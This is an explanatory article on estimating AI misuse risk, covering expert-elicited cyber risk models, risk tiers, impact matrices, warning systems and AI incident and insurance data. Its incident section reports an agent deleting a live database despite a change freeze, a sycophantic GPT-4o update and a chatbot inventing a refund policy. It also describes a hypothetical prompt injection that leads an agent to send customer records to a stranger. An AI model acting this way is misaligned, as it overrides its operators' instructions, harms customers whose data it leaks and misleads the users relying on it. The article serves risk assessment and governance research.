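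The mean here is $2.75 million, nearly twice the best guess, because the loss could be much higher than that guess but not much lower.

The researchers combine the parameters with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a random value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. After 100,000 repetitions, for example, the researchers can see the average loss and how often the loss exceeds any given amount. They can then say, for instance, that there is a 10% chance that expected losses are above $1 billion a year.

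Taking all the answers from one expert at a time keeps related estimates together. Suppose a cautious expert predicts 100 attacks with a 5% success rate, and an alarmed one predicts 400 attacks with a 20% success rate. They expect 5 and 80 successful attacks, an average of 42.5. If the computer mixed their answers at random, it would sometimes pair one expert's number of attacks with the other's success rate, which neither expert believes, and the average would fall to about 31.

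The simulation still leaves out some of the uncertainty. The experts' ranges cover their uncertainty about the average loss, but not how much losses vary between attacks. Murray and colleagues say the method probably underestimates the risk if rare attacks do enormous damage, and they recommend modeling such attacks separately. Their model also doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more criminals would probably try an attack if it became easier.

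### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed only one scenario, in which an organized criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Even this scenario required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

Without AI, the researchers assumed that there were 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. They estimated that 6.4% of attempts succeed and that each success costs about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery:

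10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked whether this was plausible by estimating the criminals' income. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they considered reasonable. This check can rule out an absurd answer but not a moderately wrong one, and published figures for the average ransom differ by a factor of about five.

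For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then looked for implausible answers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of October 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI can write convincing personal emails. A model that could solve every task in the benchmarks would increase expected harm further. These results predate Claude Mythos Preview and Astra, so they don't describe the current risk.

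In the other two scenarios, espionage by powerful states and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell. The simulated experts' reasoning was that the AI tools of the time might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. Because of this flaw in the method, a fall in expected harm may have little to do with AI.

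Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. If the same is true of the other scenarios, their published results are much too low.

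Human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that with AI a parameter would be a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they think the others might be right. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts adjusted for disagreement much better than others.

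Other simplifications push the estimates up. The researchers assumed that attackers had full access to the models and that defenders did nothing new in response. They say nobody should use the exact numbers to make decisions yet, but that the results can help compare risks and decide which to address first.

### A worked example

The same calculation works for the hypothetical model that finds and exploits software flaws. All the numbers here are invented.

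Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks a year without the model. They have a 20% chance of getting into a company's network, a 50% chance of spreading through it once inside, and a 40% chance of then locking the data. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 4%. If each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is:

20 × 50 × 0.04 × $1 million = $40 million a year

The developer tests the model on 50 software flaws. Experts estimate how each parameter would change if criminals had a model that could exploit 20, 30 or 40 of those flaws. They think the model would help criminals get into a network but wouldn't help with the later steps. For a model that can exploit 40 flaws, they put the chance of getting in at 60%, which raises the overall success rate to 12%. They also expect more groups to take part, make more attempts and choose richer targets.

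| Flaws exploited | Groups | Attempts per group | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected harm | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | 50 | 4% | $1 million | $40 million | |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 5% | $1 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| 30 | 25 | 80 | 8% | $1.25 million | $200 million | $160 million |
| 40 | 30 | 100 | 12% | $1.5 million | $540 million | $500 million |

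No parameter more than triples, but together they make the expected harm 13.5 times as high.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most $200 million of expected harm a year. If harm rises steadily between the scores in the table, a model reaches this limit at about 31 flaws. By this estimate, the capability threshold of 40 in the earlier example is too high, since a model just below it would add almost $500 million.

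The calculation can also show whether safeguards are good enough. Suppose the developer's safeguards prevent four-fifths of the added harm. A model that exploits 40 flaws would then add $100 million instead of $500 million, and the developer could release it without exceeding the limit. Murray and colleagues criticize existing frameworks for not measuring how much safeguards reduce the risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are sufficient.

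But the threshold depends heavily on each guess. If every loss in the table were ten times as high, a model that exploits only 20 flaws would add $200 million, and the threshold would fall from 31 to 20. If every loss were a tenth as high, a model that exploits 40 flaws would add only $50 million, and the threshold would be above 40. A tenfold error in one parameter can therefore change whether the developer needs safeguards.

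The model that exploits 40 flaws makes expected harm 13.5 times the baseline whatever the typical loss is, because an error in that loss changes both figures by the same factor. This is one reason to trust comparisons more than totals. An error about the model's effect is worse because it changes the comparison too. If the model let each group make 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, expected harm would be $5.4 billion, or 135 times the baseline.

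A company that took this uncertainty seriously might treat the best estimate of 31 as a rough guide. For example, it could start preparing safeguards at a score of 20 and require them at 30.

### False precision

Critics can object that a figure such as $540 million looks like a measurement but is a product of guesses. Koessler and colleagues raise a related concern that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

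In the example, a company could do this without making any guess look dishonest. If it reduced each of the four numbers for the strongest model by 30%, it would assume 21 groups, 70 attempts per group, a success rate of 8.4% and a loss of $1.05 million. Each number would still be above the baseline, but the expected harm would fall from $540 million to about $130 million, and the company could release the model without any safeguards.

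Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also ask different people to estimate different steps, so that no one person could easily manipulate the total. However, Murray and colleagues keep the same experts throughout, because estimating one part of an attack helps them estimate the others.

Murray and colleagues answer the charge of false precision partly by giving ranges instead of single numbers, so readers can see how uncertain the experts are. This helps only if the experts know how uncertain they are, and comparing their ranges suggests that some do not.

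They also argue that experts can miss their disagreements when they describe risks in words instead of numbers. Two experts might both say that a model "significantly" helps criminals, even if one means a 10% increase and the other a tenfold increase. In the pilot, comparing the numbers showed that the two groups disagreed, and discussing them showed why. Experts have much less to dispute when a framework describes a risk only as "severe".

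Perhaps the best reply is that capability thresholds also depend on guesses about risk, even if nobody writes those guesses down. The researchers who set the threshold at 40 flaws accepted almost $500 million of added harm a year without knowing it. Leaving the risk unestimated would have avoided false precision, but it would not have made their decision any better informed.

These replies are good reasons to make and publish the estimates, but weaker reasons to let an estimate decide whether a company can release a model. Neither Koessler and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues recommend that yet.

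Numerical estimates also make it easier to discover mistakes. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't increase, the researchers have to review the model. One of the cyber risk models uses BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws that an AI model must find, exploit or fix. It predicts that once AI models can do every task, the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice.

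Even with this test, it would be hard to link a change in crime to a particular level of AI capability, because models improve while researchers are still collecting data on attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore also want to predict the results of experiments in which people attempt cyberattacks with and without AI, and to publish the predictions before the experiments begin.

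## Third view: grade warnings by expected impact

The third view places AI models in several tiers, each with its own required measures, rather than using a single limit to separate models that need extra safeguards from those that don't. A developer or government chooses a model's tier by estimating how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Weather services also use several warning levels, because a storm that may close a few roads calls for a different response from one that may flood a city.

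### Tiers defined by expected harm

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss what such tiers should look like. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines them as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards apply. Jonas Schuett and Malcolm Murray, who worked on the second view's risk thresholds and risk models, are among its authors, and the two views share most of their methods. But the second view uses risk estimates mainly to help a developer choose a capability threshold, while the third uses them to determine a model's tier, which can change even if the model doesn't.

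For example, someone might discover a new jailbreak for a model that has been on sale for a year, or a skilled criminal group might start using the model. The model's test scores wouldn't change, so a capability threshold would require nothing new. Caputo and colleagues would combine the old scores with the new information about attackers and, if the risk had risen far enough, move the model up a tier and require more safeguards. They would also give a model a provisional tier before training, based on the computing power and data the developer plans to use, so that the developer can secure the weights in time.

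They illustrate the tiers with a grid of likelihood and severity. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. These examples contain a hidden judgment about how much worse the serious harm is. If the insignificant harm counts as 1 unit, the limit on expected harm must lie between 0.85 and 0.95 units. A serious harm of S units then has to satisfy two conditions:

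0.01 × S < 0.95, so S < 95

0.05 × S > 0.85, so S > 17

The verdicts therefore fit a single limit only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. A large terrorist attack is far more than 95 times as bad as a minor online fraud, so a 1% chance of such an attack would be unacceptable on this scale. This is a good reason to insist on Caputo and colleagues' recommendation that each category correspond to a quantitative measure.

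Proponents of this view want to quantify expected impact wherever the evidence allows. Cyberattacks are a promising case, because companies already report many incidents and because minor attacks on weak systems will probably come before major ones on strong systems. Damage to fundamental rights is much harder to quantify. For such harms, they suggest describing harmful scenarios and assigning the top tier to a scenario that occurs in full and a lower tier to one that occurs in part. They would use capability tests only where scenarios don't work either.

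Because estimates are uncertain, each tier should include a safety buffer. For instance, if an estimate could be too low by a factor of two and a tier begins at $200 million of expected harm, a model with an estimate above $100 million would go into that tier. Caputo and colleagues would make the buffers larger for higher tiers, where a mistake does more damage.

The Oxford meeting did not settle how a tier should determine the safeguards. One option is a risk budget, which lets a developer choose any combination of safeguards that reduces the risk enough. This rewards developers for finding cheaper ways to reduce risk, but it requires a reliable measure of how well each safeguard works. Alternatively, a regulator can require particular safeguards for each tier, such as strong protection for model weights, whatever they cost. If attackers can remove the safeguards, a very capable model may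 belong in the unacceptable tier under either option.

Researchers also disagree about whether benefits can justify risk. Caputo and colleagues think that a model's benefits could sometimes justify a higher risk, although nobody can yet measure them well enough to make the comparison. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Their proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, would let regulators weigh benefits only below that level.

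### Where experts disagreed

In autumn 2024, researchers from Oxford, GovAI and the OECD invited 379 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements about AI thresholds, and 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the average answers on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

The experts surveyed tended to reject a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks, with an average rating of −0.67. This is only weak support for graded tiers, because some experts may have wanted separate limits for separate harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with having more than two tiers of risk threshold, and nearly a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical.

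They were also divided on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Most thought the company should disclose it publicly and inform the main parties concerned, but they disagreed on further measures. One of the most divisive questions in the survey was whether capability thresholds should determine a pause in development. This is a problem for the third view, since a warning tier does little good unless people know what to do when a model reaches it.

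Private-sector participants were less keen than others on deriving capability thresholds from risk, giving the idea an average score of −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their survey questions may have implied that thresholds were.

### How much harm is catastrophic?

A tier based on harm needs a scale of severity. Laws, company frameworks and research papers already contain several, and they differ widely. One of the most detailed is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked experts to rate AI risks on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The table compares its top three levels with the cut-offs in California's SB 53 and OpenAI's framework.

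| Scale | Level | People harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI | Severe | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
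| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's law, substantial on the researchers' scale, and below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between the researchers' severe and catastrophic levels, at least as the paper summarizes them.

The scales also imply different trade-offs between lives and money. If the cut-offs for deaths and damage within each scale are equally bad, California's equate each death or serious injury with $20 million of damage, while the researchers' catastrophic cut-offs equate each death with $100,000. Suppose one attack kills 100 people and another causes $1.5 billion of damage but no deaths. The first is worse at California's rate, but the second is 150 times as bad at the researchers' rate. Neither group necessarily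 meant its cut-offs to be equivalent, and Saeri and colleagues warn that theirs may not be. But anyone who combines deaths and dollars into one measure of expected harm has to choose a rate.

Other standards avoid the choice by leaving out numbers. Drafts of the EU's Code of Practice called for risk tiers, and one asked developers to state when they would stop because they could not keep risk below "an unacceptable level". That passage doesn't define the level in deaths or money. When Stelling and colleagues assessed Meta's outcome-based framework, it had no severity scores either.

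Raman and colleagues recommend graded scales that might run from 10 deaths to 10 million. They would set thresholds where the increase in risk is "substantial", so a developer has time to act before it becomes severe. They point out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one.

Yet their thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe what a model can do. The cyber threshold, for example, covers models expert enough to help create new or highly sophisticated attacks. They concede that teaching novices about weapons might be tolerable if the novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Without reliable estimates of that chance, they prefer a cautious capability threshold. So when nobody can estimate how likely a harm is, a method that starts from harm can end up close to the first view.

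### How experts rated the risks

Saeri and colleagues tried to get such estimates from 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause each level of harm by late 2030. The table shows four of the five risks they rated most severe, assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards.

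| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |

Competition and cyberattacks have the same average severity, but the experts gave cyberattacks a higher chance of catastrophe. The intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real, but average severity would not show it even if it were. The list also supports starting from harm, because no test of a single model can measure competition between developers or the concentration of power.

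The experts' probabilities are very high. Even with practical safeguards in place, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be more than 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. But the risks overlap, so the experts probably had a lower combined chance in mind. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

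Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of expert belief rather than measured frequencies, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below 10%. The study is more useful for deciding which risks to examine first than for judging how dangerous a particular model is.

### Proposals for AI warning systems

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes looking for early warning signs in AI research. Experts first list the advances that would have to come before some major change, then map which advances depend on which. From this map they choose "canaries", named after the birds miners took underground because they reacted to bad air before people did. These are the advances that would make many others possible or that lie on the only route to an important one.

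Researchers looking for canaries for election manipulation, for instance, would ask people who run online political campaigns what limits their influence. If they said that voters stop talking to bots once they recognize them, language experts would map the advances needed to make bots more convincing. Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method to find canaries for AI that matches an average adult at economically useful tasks. They used interviews with 25 experts but drew the map themselves. One of their three canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations.

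They presented these as illustrations and had not carried out the full method with a group of experts. Only a record of correct and incorrect predictions could show whether it works. The method assumes there will be time to respond between a canary and the change it signals, and publishing the map might help researchers make the dangerous advance sooner. A canary can give early notice of a hazard, but someone else has to work out who is exposed.

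Someone also has to respond to the warnings. RAND, a US research organization, recommends deciding in advance which developments should make governments revise their plans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that can complete several-week software projects without help.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) goes further and assigns the responses. It covers models that AI companies use internally and borrows from the rules that protect banks against a financial crisis. In its first layer, testers report dangerous abilities or security breaches to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a group responsible for that kind of threat, and the group already has a plan for steps such as isolating a network or revoking access. Because the coordinator sees reports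 from every company, it could notice that the same jailbreak works on several companies' models.

The second layer uses three measures to decide how strict a company's precautions should be. One estimates how much a model could affect if it acted against its developer's intent:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. Suppose a model has 100 units of training compute and an autonomy of 0.8. If a few researchers use it on isolated machines and its reach is 0.05, the result is 4. If the company then connects it to much of its software and its reach rises to 0.5, the result is 40, although the model hasn't changed. The formula therefore accounts for exposure but not vulnerability.

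The other measures are how many hours experts have spent trying to break the model and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has greater access. For equally independent testers, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary outside access.

Mehta calls these access weights placeholders and describes no experiments. The US agencies in the proposal have no power to require such reports. The banking comparison also has limits, because a model's abilities don't appear in accounts as a bank's capital does, and no central bank could rescue the system after a failure. Mehta acknowledges the objection that the measures might look rigorous and give false reassurance, and suggests exercises to test whether they improve the response.

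*R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) proposes four tiers for how closely a company should watch an AI system after deciding to use it. The tier depends on the severity of the possible harm, the number of people exposed, the evidence that safeguards work, how current that evidence is, and whether anyone would detect a failure in time. The table gives the suggested schedule.

| Tier | Check for warning signs | Human review | Retest safeguards | Renew permission to operate |
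|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | Within 90 days |
| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | Within 180 days |
| T3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | Within 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | Within 365 days |

The model that exploits software flaws would start in T1, because it could do severe harm and nobody has yet shown that its safeguards work. Good evidence could move it down to T2 but no further. In an impact matrix, by contrast, a severe event can fall to the lowest level if it is unlikely enough. Srivastava's rule doesn't rely on a doubtful probability, but it keeps some very unlikely harms under close watch.

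Srivastava says this approach has not been empirically validated. The demonstration uses an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In one test, none of 25 attempts to force an excessive refund succeeds, but the true success rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the chosen limit of 10%, so the company can't treat the safeguard as proven. The example shows how to apply the rules, but only a trial could show whether the tiers prevent more harm than watching the most frequent failures.

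### An illustrative impact matrix for AI

The matrix below is an invented example that no developer or government has adopted. It shows the chance that releasing a model with its planned safeguards will cause a given amount of extra damage within a year. As in Taggart and Wilke's repaired weather matrix, each column covers losses of at least a certain size, and the highest color in any column becomes the warning.

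| Chance in a year | At least $100 million | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | Amber | Red | Red |
| 1% to under 10% | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| 0.1% to under 1% | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Under 0.1% | Green | Green | Green |

Each cell's color depends on its expected loss. Multiplying a cell's lowest probability by its lowest loss gives $1 million for yellow cells, $10 million for amber cells and at least $100 million for red cells. Each color has a set of actions for the developer, who controls the model, and for others who can protect the systems the model might attack.

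| Color | Developer's action | Action by others |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The evaluation team repeats its tests before the next release | Software makers fix flaws as usual |
| Yellow | The security team monitors use and closes attackers' accounts | The US cybersecurity agency CISA tells companies which flaws to patch first |
| Amber | The chief executive limits exploit writing to vetted security professionals | Software makers use the model to find and fix flaws in their products |
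| Red | The board withholds the model from the public and strengthens security for its weights | CISA coordinates urgent repairs with software makers and hospitals |

In the worked example for the second view, models that exploited 20, 30 and 40 of the test's 50 flaws added $20 million, $160 million and $500 million of expected harm a year, respectively. These averages don't show how likely the largest losses are, so they aren't enough to place a model on the matrix. Suppose the strongest model has a 60% chance of causing at least $100 million of damage, a 12% chance of at least $1 billion and a 1.5% chance of at least $10 billion, which is compatible with its $500 million average. Suppose also that the weaker models' chances are lower in proportion to their expected harm.

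| Model | At least $100 million | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits 20 flaws | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.06% | Yellow |
| Exploits 30 flaws | 19% | 3.8% | 0.5% | Amber |
| Exploits 40 flaws | 60% | 12% | 1.5% | Red |
| Exploits 40 flaws, with safeguards that prevent four-fifths of the harm | 12% | 2.4% | 0.3% | Amber |

The model that exploits 30 flaws needed no safeguards under the earlier limit of $200 million, but it gets an amber warning on the matrix, so the developer has to restrict it. The strongest model drops from red to amber once it has effective safeguards. If criminals then stole its weights, they could remove those safeguards, and the warning would return to red without any change in the test score.

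Having several warning levels also makes some errors less serious. If all the probabilities for the strongest model were ten times too high, the correct warning would be amber instead of red. The developer would have been too strict, but would still have needed some safeguards. With a single limit, the same error could lead the developer to withhold a model it could have released without safeguards.

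The matrix's usefulness depends on the probabilities people put into it. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, so all 24 risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues would be red even with practical safeguards. Those figures cover all AI systems together, whereas the matrix covers one model. But if experts gave similar answers about individual models, every model would be red and the colors would no longer help set priorities.

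A real matrix would also need a scale for deaths, and the warning would take the higher of the two colors. This would avoid putting a price on a life in each calculation, but whoever drew up the scales would still have to decide how many deaths belong in the same column as $1 billion of damage.

### Where the comparison with weather holds and fails

The comparison works best for exposure and vulnerability, which matter for cyberattacks as they do for storms. In both cases, the organization that understands the hazard rarely knows enough about the other factors that determine the harm. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than AI companies to find out what malicious groups can do.

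Unlike a weather service, a developer can often prevent the hazard by withholding the model. This makes a warning more valuable, because the response can remove most of the danger at its source, but it also makes the warning harder to check. A forecaster can measure whether a storm arrived, but if a board withholds a model after a red warning and no attacks follow, nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

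The developer's control also creates a conflict of interest. Unlike the Met Office, an AI company earns money from the thing whose danger it is estimating. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk.

A company loses this control when it publishes a model's weights because, as Raman and colleagues stress, it can no longer withdraw the model. From then on, much like a weather service, it can warn people and help them prepare but can't stop the hazard itself.

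Attackers also respond to defenses. Suppose a storm would damage 10 of 100 similar hospitals at random. If half of the hospitals strengthen their roofs enough to withstand it, the expected number damaged falls to five. But if criminals plan to attack 10 hospitals and half of the 100 improve their security, the criminals can attack 10 of the other 50, and the total damage may not fall. Some criminals might give up if easy targets became scarce, but a forecast that leaves out their choices would overstate the benefit of partial protection.

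For the same reason, a safeguard's past performance may not last. Srivastava points out that the number of attempts at misuse depends on the system and its controls, so a test result holds only for the version tested and the amount of effort testers put in. Warnings can also help attackers. Hospitals can use a public alert that a model is good at finding flaws in a certain browser to decide what to patch, but criminals can use it to decide where to look. An AI warning service might therefore have to inform software makers before the public, whereas a storm warning can go to everyone at once.

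Finally, forecasters see many storms every winter, and the physics stays the same, so they can check their probabilities against what happened. AI models can change substantially within months, and Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. The probabilities in an AI matrix therefore have to come largely from expert judgment. Checking that judgment would require records of attacks, including which model the attackers used and how much damage they did.

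## Can loss data for AI systems be built?

Insurers keep records of losses from house fires and car crashes, and use them to predict the next year's losses. Comparable records for AI would let a developer check its risk estimates against real damage. They would also weaken the Frontier Model Forum's case for capability thresholds, which relies partly on AI developers having no such data.

### From loss records to an expected loss

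An insurer needs to know what happened, what caused it and what it cost. It also needs to know the exposure, meaning how many customers it covered and how much they used the product. These figures must include customers who lost nothing, because nobody can work out how common losses are from the losses alone.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. It recommends that a record of an AI incident include the cause, the estimated cost, the model and product version, the kind of harm, the organizations involved, and any logs of what the agent did. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, and many of the co-authors work for insurers or brokers.

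Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents. In one year 950 of them have no loss and 50 make one claim each.

| Cost of claim | Number of claims | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 40 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | 9 | $900,000 |
| $2 million | 1 | $2 million |
| All claims | 50 | $3.3 million |

The frequency is 50 claims per 1,000 companies a year, or 5%. The average claim costs $66,000, so the expected annual loss is 5% of that, or $3,300 per company.

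The insurer also draws a severity curve, which gives the share of claims that cost at least a given amount. Here every claim costs at least $10,000, 20% cost at least $100,000 and 2% cost at least $2 million. By fitting a formula to these points, the insurer can estimate the chance of a $20 million claim, even though it has never had one.

This last step is the weakest because one claim accounts for 61% of the year's losses. Without it, the expected loss would be $1,300 per company instead of $3,300. An insurer can tell whether such a year was unusual from decades of claims, but not from one or two years of them.

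### What AI incident databases hold

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents. In one of them, the AI Incident Database, incident 1152 is a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a companion paper's count of 3,054 publicly documented incidents between 2024 and 2026.

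Three thousand incidents are enough to learn what kinds of things go wrong, but not what they cost. Trout and colleagues believe that public databases rarely if ever give an incident's exact dollar cost. The databases also don't record how often people used the same system without trouble.

The databases also depend on somebody noticing a failure and reporting it. Deepfake fraud is the most frequent recent problem in the 3,054 incidents. In one 2024 case, criminals imitated an executive of the engineering firm Arup on a video call and stole $25 million. Model drift, in which a system slowly gets worse as the world becomes less like the data it learned from, doesn't appear at all. Yet Leung and colleagues found seven insurance products that advertise cover for drift and only three for deepfake fraud. Drift may seldom cause serious losses, or companies may lose money to it without finding out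 why. The databases can't show which explanation is right, because a gradual decline in accuracy doesn't make the news.

The lack of a count of uses matters just as much. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company built an index of incidents from public incident reports, company disclosures and lawsuits, and an index of use from message counts, business spending and similar figures. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%. Over the two years, incidents rose fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. Without the index of use, the rise in incidents could be mistaken for a fourfold increase in how dangerous AI is.

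Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions and that the incident index combines very different events. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to honor it. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If the rate of incidents fell by 80% while the average cost rose tenfold, the expected loss per use would double.

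### Disputed causes, new models and private claims

Even a well-documented loss may have no agreed cause. Suppose a company's AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends customer records to a stranger. The model's developer, the firm that built the agent, the company that gave it access to the records and the attacker all contributed. By the time investigators arrive, the page may have changed. If someone kept the logs, they can run the same request on the model without the surrounding software to see whether it makes the same mistake.

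Insurers may also file similar losses under different headings. An invented legal citation can count as professional negligence or as a technology error, and a fake video of an executive can lead to a crime claim or a cyber claim. Someone counting AI losses would have to search all these categories.

The cause is even harder to establish for the hypothetical model that finds and exploits software flaws. A hospital's cyber insurer will know that criminals got in through a flaw and how much the recovery cost, but probably not whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, let alone which model. The developer might find the attack in its own logs, but it won't have those logs if the criminals ran a copy of the model on their own computers.

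AI also changes faster than claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues note that valuable claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, while the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, after a year the insurer would be pricing agents that can complete tasks eight times as long as the agents in its data could. One advantage of fast replacement is that a hidden defect has less time to cause losses than asbestos did.

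Many of the best records are private. Companies often settle lawsuits out of court, and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but those reports will mostly be available only to the authorities. Insurers usually use a table called a loss triangle to track how the cost of each year's claims grows as cases are settled. Leung and colleagues found no published loss triangle for any of the AI insurance products they studied. Two of the main sellers had been in the market for less than two years. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses for that product.

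### What years without a catastrophe can prove

None of these problems would matter much for catastrophes if a few quiet years were good evidence of safety. Suppose catastrophes occur at random, at an average rate of r per year. The probability of having none in n years is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n quiet years, statisticians look for the rate at which such a quiet period would have only a 5% chance:

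e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 per year |
| 10 | 0.3 per year |
| 100 | 0.03 per year |
| 3,000 | 0.001 per year |

OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago. If there has been no AI catastrophe since then, the record is compatible with an average of three catastrophes every four years, but also with one every million years. A regulator would have to wait 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the rate was below one every 1,000 years.

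Counting each model separately doesn't lower the upper bound on total catastrophes per year. If 20 models have each run for four years, that gives 80 model-years without a catastrophe and a bound of 3.75% per model per year. Across all 20 models, the bound is still 0.75 catastrophes a year. It also assumes a constant rate. If only the past year's models resemble today's, only one year of data is relevant, and the bound rises to three catastrophes a year.

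Nuclear power faced a milder version of this problem. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study confirmed the order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. Ruling out the insurers' figure would take 1,200 reactor-years without an incident, which is 12 years of operation for 100 reactors. AI has no such fleet of similar machines that run for decades.

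### Many customers, one model

An insurer's results normally become more predictable as it adds customers, because a fire in one house rarely means a fire in another across the country. AI customers' losses are less independent because three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become too flattering, sometimes reinforcing users' delusions. The company reversed the update a week later, but until then the problem could affect everyone who used the model.

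Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, prove that adding customers can't remove this kind of risk. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and their claims average $1,000 each in a normal year. There is also a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that raises the average to $100,000. The expected loss is then:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,990 per company

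An insurer that charges each customer $2,500 collects $25 million a year and makes a good profit in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year it owes $1 billion. If it doubled to 20,000 customers, it would collect $50 million a year and owe $2 billion in the bad year, so growth doesn't make it any safer.

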